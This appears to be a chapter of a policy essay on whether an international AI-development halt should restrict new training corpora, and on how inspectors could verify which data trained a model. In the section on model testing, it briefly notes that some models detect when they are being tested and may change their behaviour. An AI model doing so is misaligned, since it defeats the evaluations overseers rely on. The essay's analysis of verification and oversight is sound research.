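Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without a further step. A corpus changes a model only when someone trains the model on it. If inspectors can keep the parish histories out of training runs, as the 2025 agreement already allows for runs above 10^22 FLOP, they do not need to stop the volunteer from scanning them. Restricting the use of a corpus may therefore achieve the same aim as restricting its collection.

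One reply is that inspectors would not see the smaller runs. The s1 team fine-tuned its model with about 1/400 of the compute that would require approval, so a developer could do a lot with a small set of expert-made problems before an inspector had the right to inspect. A use rule could formally cover small runs, but a government would struggle to enforce it.

Another reply is that a country may withdraw from the agreement on twelve months' notice, and any corpora its companies had built up would be ready for use on the day it left. Scher and colleagues address the same danger for chips in their Article VI, which lets the Executive Council limit annual production so that no country can stockpile enough to build superintelligence soon after withdrawing. They propose no equivalent limit for data.

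For ordinary text, such a limit would achieve little, because the existing stock already exceeds what any capped run could use. A country that broke out of the agreement would be limited by its supply of chips long before it ran short of text. The worry is more reasonable for graded tasks, which take experts time to write and check. A government that wanted to restrict their production might not need to classify it as research, because Article I of the 2025 draft commits parties not to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI", and a programme to make millions of difficult tasks for general-purpose models could be such an activity.

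### Six possible rules

If negotiators wanted to restrict some corpora and leave others alone, they could choose among at least six rules:

- By purpose: nobody may make a corpus mainly to train general-purpose models.
- By expected effect: nobody may make a corpus that is likely to make general-purpose models significantly more capable.
- By recipient: nobody may supply a new corpus to a developer of general-purpose models.
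- By content: certain kinds of data may form only a limited share of what a general-purpose model trains on.
- By cut-off date: general-purpose models may train only on a fixed list of data, or on data that existed before a set date.
- By monitoring: suppliers and developers report new training corpora to inspectors, but the rule forbids nothing.

The purpose and effect rules restrict collecting a corpus, while the content and cut-off rules restrict using it. A recipient rule falls in between, because it lets people make a corpus but limits who may have it.

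Eight cases show how the rules differ. The library scans newspapers for its readers, and an AI company later buys the scans to train a general-purpose model. The transcription firm and the vendor sell to developers of general-purpose models. The hospital is building one diagnostic tool, and the protein consortium trains only protein models. In the last case, experts write questions to test whether a model could automate AI research.

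In the table, "free" means the rule sets no limit. "No training" means people may make and sell the corpus, but nobody may train a general-purpose model on it.

| Case | Purpose | Expected effect | Recipient | Content | Cut-off date | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library scans newspapers | Free | Probably free | Free | Free | No training | Free |
| AI company buys the scans | Free | Probably free | Banned | Free | No training | Report |
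| Linguists record a language | Free | Free | Free | Free | No training | Free |
| Firm transcribes a million hours of video | Banned | Unclear | Banned | Depends on the subject | No training | Report |
| Hospital labels scans | Free | Probably free | Free | Free | No training | Free |
| Vendor sells graded coding tasks | Banned | Probably banned | Banned | Limited share | No training | Report |
| Consortium measures proteins | Free | Probably free | Free | Free | No training | Free |
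| Experts write a dangerous-capability test | Free | Unclear | Free if only inspectors hold it | Free | No training | Report |

Only the cut-off date affects the linguists, but every rule affects the vendor in some way. Most of the disagreement is about the company that buys the newspapers, the video transcripts and the test.

### Two identical corpora

Suppose a state archive transcribes 50,000 hours of court hearings so that historians can search them. An AI company transcribes the same recordings with the same software, because it hopes its next model will learn to follow long arguments. The two sets of files are identical, with about 600 million tokens each.

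A rule based on purpose would ban the company's transcripts but allow the archive's, even though a model would learn the same things from either. If the archive puts its transcripts online, the company could delete its own and download the archive's. It could also give the archive a grant to transcribe more hearings and ask for nothing in return. The rule would also not cover the company that buys the newspaper scans, because nobody made the scans for training.

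The thought experiment shows that purpose has no effect of its own on what a model learns, but purpose could still be useful evidence of how much a corpus will raise capability. The archive transcribes whatever hearings it holds, whereas the company picks recordings that it expects to improve a model. The two corpora in this example would raise capability equally, but across many corpora, those that companies order for training will probably raise it more. A purpose rule also lets the archivist work without guessing what a future developer might do with the transcripts.

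The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem, because many poisonous chemicals also have ordinary uses. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine. The "types and quantities" must also be consistent with that purpose, so a factory can't justify keeping a hundred tonnes of a poison by saying it is for a small experiment.

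A halt agreement could use the same kind of evidence. Labels on 200,000 chest X-rays would fit a hospital's plan to build a tool for reading chest X-rays. If the hospital paid doctors to write out their reasoning on two million cases from every branch of medicine, inspectors could reasonably ask why a chest X-ray tool would require them. The vendor's coding tasks would be hard to explain as anything but training or testing material.

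The size of a corpus is a less helpful test for libraries, because it is normal for a large library to want a million scanned books. Size also fails as a test for small corpora. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a weapons production facility excludes plants that can make less than one tonne of certain chemicals. A comparable exemption for small corpora would allow a set of about a thousand well-chosen problems, which can be enough to noticeably improve a model's mathematics.

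The convention also puts the burden on whoever has the chemical, since everything toxic counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. The same rule for data would make every archivist explain every project. The 2025 agreement contains a much narrower presumption. Under its Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove the developer's intent. Negotiators could add a presumption for certain corpora, such as large sets of graded tasks in programming or AI research, and apply an ordinary purpose test to everything else.

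### Predicting the effect

A rule based on expected effect would treat the archive's transcripts and the company's the same way. It would also come closest to what supporters of a halt care about. But it would be hard to apply, because someone would have to predict the effect before the corpus exists.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Predicting the contribution of one corpus among many is at least as hard. In Norway, a fair test of what books and newspapers added took two training runs, each large enough to need approval under a halt. Smaller tests need less compute but can give the wrong answer.

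A numerical threshold would make the rule clearer but easier to avoid. Suppose the rule banned any corpus that raised compute efficiency by more than 10 per cent. A supplier could then make ten corpora that each raised it by 9 per cent. If the gains multiplied in full, the ten corpora together would raise efficiency about 2.4-fold, and none would break the rule. An official could add up a single supplier's sales, but would struggle to do so for ten suppliers in ten countries.

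An official would have little evidence on which to judge the million hours of video. Most of the transcripts may be gossip and football commentary. A small part might be engineers explaining how they find faults, which could be useful to a general-purpose model. Nobody would know until someone had transcribed the recordings and trained a model on the transcripts.

Under an effect rule, the more useful a dangerous-capability test is, the stronger the case for banning it would be, because a good set of questions about AI research would also be good training material. Yet the 2025 agreement depends on such tests. According to MIRI's summary, the technical body may test new models to decide whether the training limits need changing, and would keep the details secret by default. An effect rule would therefore need an exception for tests, and that exception would have to depend on who holds the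 questions.

### Controlling who receives a corpus

That is the basis of a recipient rule. Under it, experts could write the test for inspectors, who would run it without giving the questions to any developer. The library could sell its scans to a genealogy service but not to an AI company. The vendor could sell coding tasks to an insurer that wanted to check its own software, but an insurer training an openly released general-purpose model would count as a developer.

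Scher similarly suggests that AI organisations secure the data they already hold, including high-quality RL environments, so that it does not spread to groups that might use it in secret. He also describes a category of high-risk organisations, whose lawful work resembles prohibited research or whose staff have the expertise to do it. Suppliers could use a list of these organisations to identify customers to refuse.

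Such a list would interfere with lawful work, though. Under a halt, AI companies could keep running their existing models, and a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs newspapers to search. A complete ban on supplying these companies would stop that use too. A narrower ban on supplying data for training would allow it, but then someone would have to check that the companies didn't train on the newspapers.

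The larger problem is publication, because once the library puts its scans online, it no longer chooses who receives them. US export rules have a related provision that depends on openness, the fundamental-research exclusion. The rules generally require a licence before anyone shares certain technology with particular foreign nationals, even inside the United States. But they don't control the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions on it for commercial or national security reasons.

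The exclusion is fairly easy to apply, because a university can check its contract to see whether anyone may stop it from publishing. It covers only the results of the research, so controlled technology that a supplier gives the university for the work stays controlled. A halt agreement with a similar exclusion would exempt the newspaper scans and the protein structures if the library and the consortium published them, but not the vendor's tasks, which its customers usually want to keep from competitors.

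However, export controls are meant to keep technology from particular people, so the government gains little by controlling something that everyone can read. Under a halt, the concern is that any developer might make a better model, and publishing a corpus gives it to all of them. A company could even pay for a set of graded tasks and release them to qualify for the exclusion.

An openness test, which makes the exclusion depend on publication, would also deny it to some of the most sympathetic cases. The hospital has to keep its patients' scans confidential. The linguists may have promised the speakers that certain stories would not leave the community. The dangerous-capability test is useful only while developers have not seen it. None of this secrecy should concern the people enforcing a halt.

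### Limits on content

Content limits apply to the training run, so they would not stop the library or the linguists from making anything. Scher's example of a limit by domain, the 5 per cent ceiling on computer code, is meant to prevent models that could do AI research by themselves. He would combine it with a maximum score on tests of AI research ability, so a model trained on less than 5 per cent code could still fail.

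In the largest run allowed under the draft cap, 5 per cent comes to 90 billion tokens. That is room for a great deal of code, and the limit would give developers a strong reason to choose it carefully. The rule also doesn't distinguish new code from old, so it would restrain the vendor's tasks only by counting them toward the same 5 per cent as all other code.

For graded tasks, even the 5 per cent is hard to define. On Mechanize's assumptions, a thousand tasks would produce 32 billion tokens of attempts. If the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens before the halt, the attempts would add only about 0.3 per cent to that total but make up all of the new training run. Drafters would have to specify which total to measure against, and whether a model's own attempts count as training data. Transcripts raise a smaller classification problem, since a lecturer who explains a program aloud is speaking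 English about code.

Limits by domain would be even harder to write for skills such as planning, which people use in every subject. Gupta and colleagues suggest that governments make more use of existing laws on data, such as those covering personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents. Those laws work because officials can usually recognise the material by looking at it. No existing law marks out text that would teach a model to plan, and it is not obvious how one could.

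Scher's other suggestion, a limit on AI-generated data, would hardly affect any of the eight cases, because people or instruments supplied the information in all of them. A carelessly worded definition might still include the video transcripts, since a speech-recognition model produces the text.

### A cut-off date

A cut-off date avoids most of these judgments. Officials would compare a developer's data with a list, much as the 2025 agreement has them compare the developer's techniques with an approved list. They would not need to know why anyone made a corpus or how much it might help. Scher and colleagues prefer numerical limits to general wording for training runs because numbers prevent many disputes about interpretation, and a date would prevent some disputes about corpora in the same way.

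Developers would still have enough text, but models would gradually go out of date. A model trained twenty years into a halt would have learned from nothing written after the halt began, although it could still look up recent articles while answering a question. Speakers of the language in the linguists' recordings would never get a general-purpose model trained on those recordings. The technical body could grant exceptions, but each one would bring back the questions about purpose and effect that the date was supposed to avoid.

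The newspapers also show that a cut-off date must specify whether it applies to the words or to the file. An issue printed in 1920 predates any cut-off, but the scan was made afterward. If the date applies to the words, digitization can keep supplying new training material for decades. If it applies to the file, developers of general-purpose models can't use the library's scans, and officials need a way to tell when a file was made.

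A cutoff date also leaves curation unrestricted, so developers could keep finding better ways to select from the frozen stock. To prevent this, the agreement would have to prescribe one standard mix of data for everyone. That would be a severe restriction, but it would remove the data as a source of progress.

Finally, a date known in advance encourages companies to buy tasks early. If Mercor's customers spent money at the June 2026 rate for a year, all of it on graded tasks at $2,000 each, they could buy about a million tasks. That is far more than the cap would let them use in one run. The date would then limit only the later invention of better tasks.

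### Monitoring without a ban

Monitoring new corpora would be similar to how the 2025 agreement handles controlled research. The company that bought the newspapers, the transcription firm and the vendor would report their corpora, and nobody would have to stop. Gupta and colleagues already recommend, for reasons unrelated to a halt, that developers keep standard records of each dataset's contents and origin.

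Such records would help to show how much new data adds to a model, a question Patel and Han left open. If models trained on a certain kind of task improved unusually fast, officials could refuse to approve more runs that used it, or propose a ban. But by then some developers would already have benefited.

Monitoring everything would be unmanageable, so the rule needs a starting point. Nuclear inspectors face the same choice with uranium. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the International Atomic Energy Agency applies its full safeguards, meaning detailed accounting and control, only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Mining and ore processing come before that point. *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*, from Australia's Department of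 Foreign Affairs and Trade, adds that the agency should concentrate its checks on material from which weapons "could readily be made".

The library's scans, the linguists' tapes and the protein measurements are closer to ore, while a graded task that comes with its software is closer to fuel, because a developer can put it straight into a training run. Inspectors could ignore the scans, tapes and measurements and track the graded tasks.

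The comparison has limits, because turning ore into fuel takes a specialised plant, whereas the Harvard team cleaned up a million scanned books in about five days on one Apple chip. An inspector could not expect to find a large building at any stage between the scan and the training run. Nor can anyone account for data by weight, since copying a file leaves the original in place. For text and measurements, the first practical place to check is the training run, while for graded tasks it may be their sale.

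Monitoring at the training run also has drawbacks when the data is private. If the hospital trained a model large enough to need approval, foreign inspectors would have the right to look at patients' scans. The 2025 agreement would require staff to log and supervise this access and would bar inspectors from taking copies away, but some patients would still reasonably object.

### Scholarship, speech and medicine

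Scher and colleagues hope that their research restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, even if the restrictions have to be fairly broad within it. A general ban on new corpora would do more than negligible damage, because it would affect many people outside AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, while the Protein Data Bank alone has had about 60,000 contributors. A ban would also affect librarians, oral historians, linguists and radiologists.

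Many of these people would stop before anyone prosecuted them. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and he counts this reduction as a benefit. But fear of prosecution also deters people whose work is legal. For a county library, scanning parish histories isn't worth even a small risk of a criminal charge, and the library has no specialist lawyer to tell it that there is no risk. Scher also warns that clumsy restrictions could harm research that nobody meant to restrict.

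How much a ban on making a corpus would restrict free expression depends on whether it also bans publishing one. Article VIII forbids publishing prohibited research, so if transcribing court hearings counted as prohibited research, putting the transcripts online could be an offence. American law on such publication bans is unsettled even for information about weapons. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may treat such information as secret from the moment someone writes it down. Suppressing a corpus of old newspapers would be much harder to defend than suppressing a bomb design.

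In medicine, the main problem would be delay. The 2025 agreement exempts diagnostic tools, and a purpose rule would not restrict the hospital's radiologists. But under an effect rule, the hospital might need an official opinion before the radiologists labelled anything, in case the labels helped general-purpose models. A use rule that covered only general-purpose models would let the radiologists start at once.

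Supporters of a strict ban can answer that all of this is small compared with the risk of extinction. Suppose a ban on new corpora lowered that risk by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations, and few people would value the freedom to scan parish histories more than that.

But the ban could also raise the risk by a hundredth of a point if it made governments slightly less willing to join a halt, or kept inspectors busy with libraries while a secret data centre went unnoticed. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem in enforcing research restrictions, so the inspectors' time is valuable. Nobody can estimate effects this small, so it is more useful to ask what a developer would gain from each loophole.

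A developer would probably gain little from scanned books, newspapers and ordinary recordings, because it already has more public text than it can use. Banning people from compiling them would greatly harm scholarship and hardly slow AI. The same is true of most scientific measurements, unless they are dangerous in their own field. A rule on what data large training runs may use seems sufficient for all of these, and it would let inspectors refuse an unusual corpus without burdening the people who made it.

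Graded tasks and expert demonstrations made for general-purpose models can matter even in small amounts, and they work in training runs too small for inspectors to see. Few scholars would miss the freedom to produce them. If any collection rule is worth having, it is probably a ban on making this material for such models. The type and quantity of material would count as evidence of its purpose, and tests held by inspectors would be exempt.

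That would still not settle the case of an insurer that orders coding tasks to test its own software. Its purpose is lawful and it is not an AI developer, but the tasks may be identical to ones that an AI company would pay for. If someone copied them and trained an existing model on them in a run below 10^22 FLOP, the training would break a use rule, but no inspector would be monitoring the run.

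## Whether anyone could check compliance

The insurer's coding tasks would probably fit on a portable hard drive, and the insurer might never notice that someone had copied them. AI chips are much easier to track, because they are expensive, need steady power and come from only a few factories.

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists several properties that make training data hard to control. One developer's use of a corpus does not reduce what is available to others. Once a corpus is online, its owner can rarely keep people from accessing it, and copies cost almost nothing and lose no quality. Storing or moving a corpus also takes very little hardware. At four bytes a token, the two hundred parish histories take up about 100 megabytes, and all the text for the largest run under the draft cap takes up about 7 terabytes, which fits on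 one large hard drive.

Most collection equipment wouldn't help an inspector much either, because a book scanner, a microphone or a historian's laptop has many uses unrelated to AI.

### Watching suppliers and their customers

Hausenloy and colleagues want to keep models from acquiring specific dangerous abilities. They do not discuss a halt, but four of their proposals would still apply to new corpora.

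A reporting requirement would make large developers and data vendors tell a government auditor each training dataset's size, sources and composition, how they filtered it, and any significant changes. The auditor could then compare the vendor's and developer's accounts of the same sale. If the vendor reported selling 4,000 graded tasks and the developer reported buying 3,000, they would have to explain the difference. But the requirement would apply only above a certain level of training spending, so it would miss a 26-minute fine-tuning run. Governments would also need many more technical staff to interpret the reports.

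Vendors would have to verify who their customers are, as banks do, and keep records of larger sales. The choice of threshold matters because a $2 million set of graded tasks may contain less text than the parish histories. A threshold in tokens could therefore cover the library and miss the vendor, while a threshold in money would do the reverse. Either way, the records would show who bought the tasks but not how the buyer used them.

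Data owners could also hide a random string, called a canary token, in a document and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers which strings to look for, and developers would have to scan their data and drop any document that contained one. If a finished model could reproduce the string, that would be good evidence that the developer had trained it on the document, though a large model may not memorise a string that appears only once in its training data. Canary tokens suit owners who don't want anyone to train on their work. But the main concern under a halt would be vendors that write tasks for willing customers, and they have no reason to plant a token.

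The last proposal is to guard datasets as closely as companies guard a model's parameters, with encryption, access controls and security audits. Scher includes a similar measure in his catalogue of 28 ways to check research restrictions. He expects it to delay secret projects at first but not to give continuing assurance that they have stalled, and some governments may already have stolen what they need. Graded tasks might be easier to protect than algorithms, which an employee can sometimes leak from memory. However, Hausenloy and colleagues point out that outsiders can extract some training data from a finished model by questioning it, and that there are few good defences against this.

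They also doubt that control over data would last long. Developers can make synthetic data privately, without a supplier, and future models may need less data.

### What a finished model could give away

Officials could test models for unexplained gains instead of tracking training data. Suppose the best lawful model scores 40 per cent on an engineering exam one year and 55 per cent the next, while every developer reports the same training compute as before. Scher argues that, because the agreement exists to hold capability down, such a rise would mean at least one input had improved.

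A gain in a model's test score would not tell officials what caused it. Engineers might have written thousands of worked examples, or a developer might have found a better filter, which neither a collection rule nor a cut-off date would forbid. The gain could also come from a new algorithm or from unreported chips. Officials would also have no firm baseline for the score, since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its inputs.

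A low score would not be conclusive either, because nobody can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which may change how they behave. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach. The test is impossible if a developer keeps the whole model secret.

### Proving which data trained a model

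Scher's most direct mechanism is a review of the training data. Inspectors would log what went into each monitored run and check it against the rules, for example with software that detects AI-written text. He warns that forbidden improvements could be hard to detect. Inspectors would also need to know that the files they reviewed were the ones the developer had used.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made the first serious attempt at that last problem. An inspector could in principle repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it was checking. Their cheaper procedure goes roughly as follows:

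1. Before training, the developer's software computes a hash of every item of data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. The software combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it will train on the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints, which are copies of its parameters at regular intervals.
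3. The inspector receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and confirms that the starting parameters and the order match.
4. The inspector tests whether the model has memorised the data at the right moments. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never met, and this advantage fades as training continues.
5. The inspector looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, retrains the suspicious stretches and a few others, and compares the results with the developer's next checkpoint.

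Fixing the order in advance makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that would have led to the same model. The memorisation test in step 4 uses a simple formula:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on item d

W is a checkpoint, and a lower loss means a better prediction. If held-out text has an average loss of 3.2 and a parish history has a loss of 2.9, M is 3.2 − 2.9 = 0.3. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that history.

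Checking 1 per cent of the data this way uses about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. For a run at the draft cap, that is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about nine days on sixteen H100s. A developer would need approval to use that much compute.

Choi and colleagues tried the procedure on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They secretly added data to one segment, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent computer code. The memorisation test missed both additions, because an inspector can't test for text they don't know about. The changes between checkpoints revealed both additions, and retraining confirmed them.

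That 5 per cent was about 25 million tokens, almost exactly the size of the parish histories. In the largest capped run, each of 18 segments would hold 100 billion tokens, so the parish histories would make up only 0.024 per cent of one segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that for the same reason it can't yet detect copyright violations, though more frequent checkpoints would help.

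The procedure also does not work for reinforcement learning, because it requires all the data to exist before training starts. The historian's folder of deeds exists by then, but the model writes its 64 attempts during the run. Inspectors therefore have the best tools for ordinary text, where new corpora are least likely to undermine a halt, and lack them for graded tasks. Demonstrations are an intermediate case, because an expert finishes writing them before training, but inspectors could easily miss a small set.

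Even a perfect proof would only connect a model to a set of files, without showing who made them, when or why. It could support a cut-off date if developers deposited the hashes of all permitted data when the halt began and inspectors checked later runs against them. But reprocessing an old book with better character-recognition software would give it a new hash.

### Progress since 2023

The inspector in Choi and colleagues' scheme sees the developer's data, code and parameters, and they left the problem of confidentiality for later work. Much of the research since then uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to tie a language model to an authorised dataset without proving every step of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs of fine-tuning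 that also cover where the data came from and which policy applied to it.

Proving a full training run still takes too much computation to be practical for transformers, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *zkLLMPoT*, describes a narrower proof. The developer first commits to a finished model, so that it can't change the model later. An auditor then chooses some passages of text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the auditor could check a proof in under half a second. Without seeing the model, an auditor could learn that it predicts parish histories suspiciously well, but could not list everything else it had trained on.

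Other researchers rely on trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner cannot tamper with and that can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. *PAL*M* (2026) notes that chips such as the H100 now have this feature, so developers could train models inside it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on privacy, still describes training large models entirely inside trusted hardware as often impractical, because most of the trusted hardware in use is on ordinary processors. It proposes training on a fast, untrusted chip while a trusted processor repeats random samples of the work. Such spot checks seem the most likely tool for checking compliance with a halt in the near term, especially as the 2025 agreement would already have put the larger clusters under inspection.

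### What disclosure laws already reveal

Two existing laws require developers to describe their training data, but neither requires proof. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office can enforce it from 2 August 2026 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The official template is six pages long and has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data.

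In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not presented as the official summary. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency, while Phi-4's document scored 33 per cent. The search predates enforcement, so it is weak evidence of what large companies would do under threat of a penalty.

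California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a general description of their training datasets. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. *Civil Code section 3111* exempts some systems, including defence systems available only to the federal government, which are among the systems that anyone checking compliance with a halt agreement would most need to know about.

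The law may not survive a lawsuit by xAI, which argues that it compels speech, destroys trade secrets and is too vague (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026. They had not published a decision by 28 November. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger other American disclosure laws, perhaps including any that Congress passed to carry out a halt. Confidential reports to inspectors would at least weaken the objection about trade secrets.

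*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends the Californian law by comparing it to an ingredient label. Rashkovich's organisation filed a brief against xAI, but the comparison is fair. It also suggests that an inspector would learn little. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a summary may name a dataset's source and when it was collected, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

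Neither law would reliably show that a corpus was new. If a developer's 2027 summary named a newspaper archive missing from its 2026 summary, an official would know that something had changed. A collection period of 2027 would show when the developer got the scans, but a library might have published them years earlier, and other companies might already have trained on them. The EU template also requires relatively little detail about licensed data, so it would probably reveal less about tasks a developer had commissioned than about a public collection of old books.

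### Evidence from collection and evidence from training

Inspectors enforcing a collection rule would look for people making data, while those enforcing a use rule would look at what enters a training run. The two kinds of evidence differ by type of corpus:

| Corpus | Signs during collection | Signs in a monitored training run |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned books | Bulk purchases, scanning sites, contractors | Old text, often with scanning errors |
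| Transcribed recordings | A modest bill for computing | Text that resembles speech |
| Licensed archives | Contracts and payments | Articles that inspectors can match to a publisher |
| Graded tasks | Supplier contracts, payments to experts | Task files and graders, plus the model's attempts |
| Scientific measurements | Laboratories, grants, public deposits | Unusual formats that are easy to recognise |

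Scanning leaves plenty of physical evidence, but even a large project can stay out of public view. The details of Anthropic's book-scanning project became public through a lawsuit, in which the court could demand the company's records. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep records for inspectors, and that an international judge approve search warrants. He notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors visit any site at short notice, although no country has used that right.

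Under a rule based on purpose, an inspector who found a scanning site would still have to establish who the scans were for.

Inspectors could check a training run in one place, but they would have a great deal of data to search. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 10,000 years to read the largest capped run's data. Random sampling would quickly find any large addition, but an inspector would have to draw about 230,000 pages for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one page of the parish histories. Software could scan everything if officials could specify what to look for, for example with a list of hashes.

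Collecting graded tasks may well leave better evidence than training does. A big programme has suppliers, invoices and thousands of contractors, any of which could lead an inspector to it. Scher ranks whistleblowing among the most useful ways to find secret projects. He cites a US financial regulator that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A contractor who writes a task may not know which developer ordered it, so the supplier's managers and engineers would be better informants.

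The draft treaties don't yet direct inspectors to these people. *Article IX* of the book version suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and placing auditors in risky organisations. The list is open-ended, but none of the measures on it is specifically about data, and a firm that hires historians might not appear on any register of AI researchers.

Small projects would be difficult to find under either kind of rule. OpenAI needed only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and a programme that size would hardly stand out in a supplier's accounts. The training could also be hard to detect. Scher considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable, and the s1 team's fine-tuning run would have taken such a cluster less than an hour. If a developer trained on forbidden tasks at that scale, inspectors would be more likely to learn of it from an employee or a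 supplier's record of the sale than from the chips.
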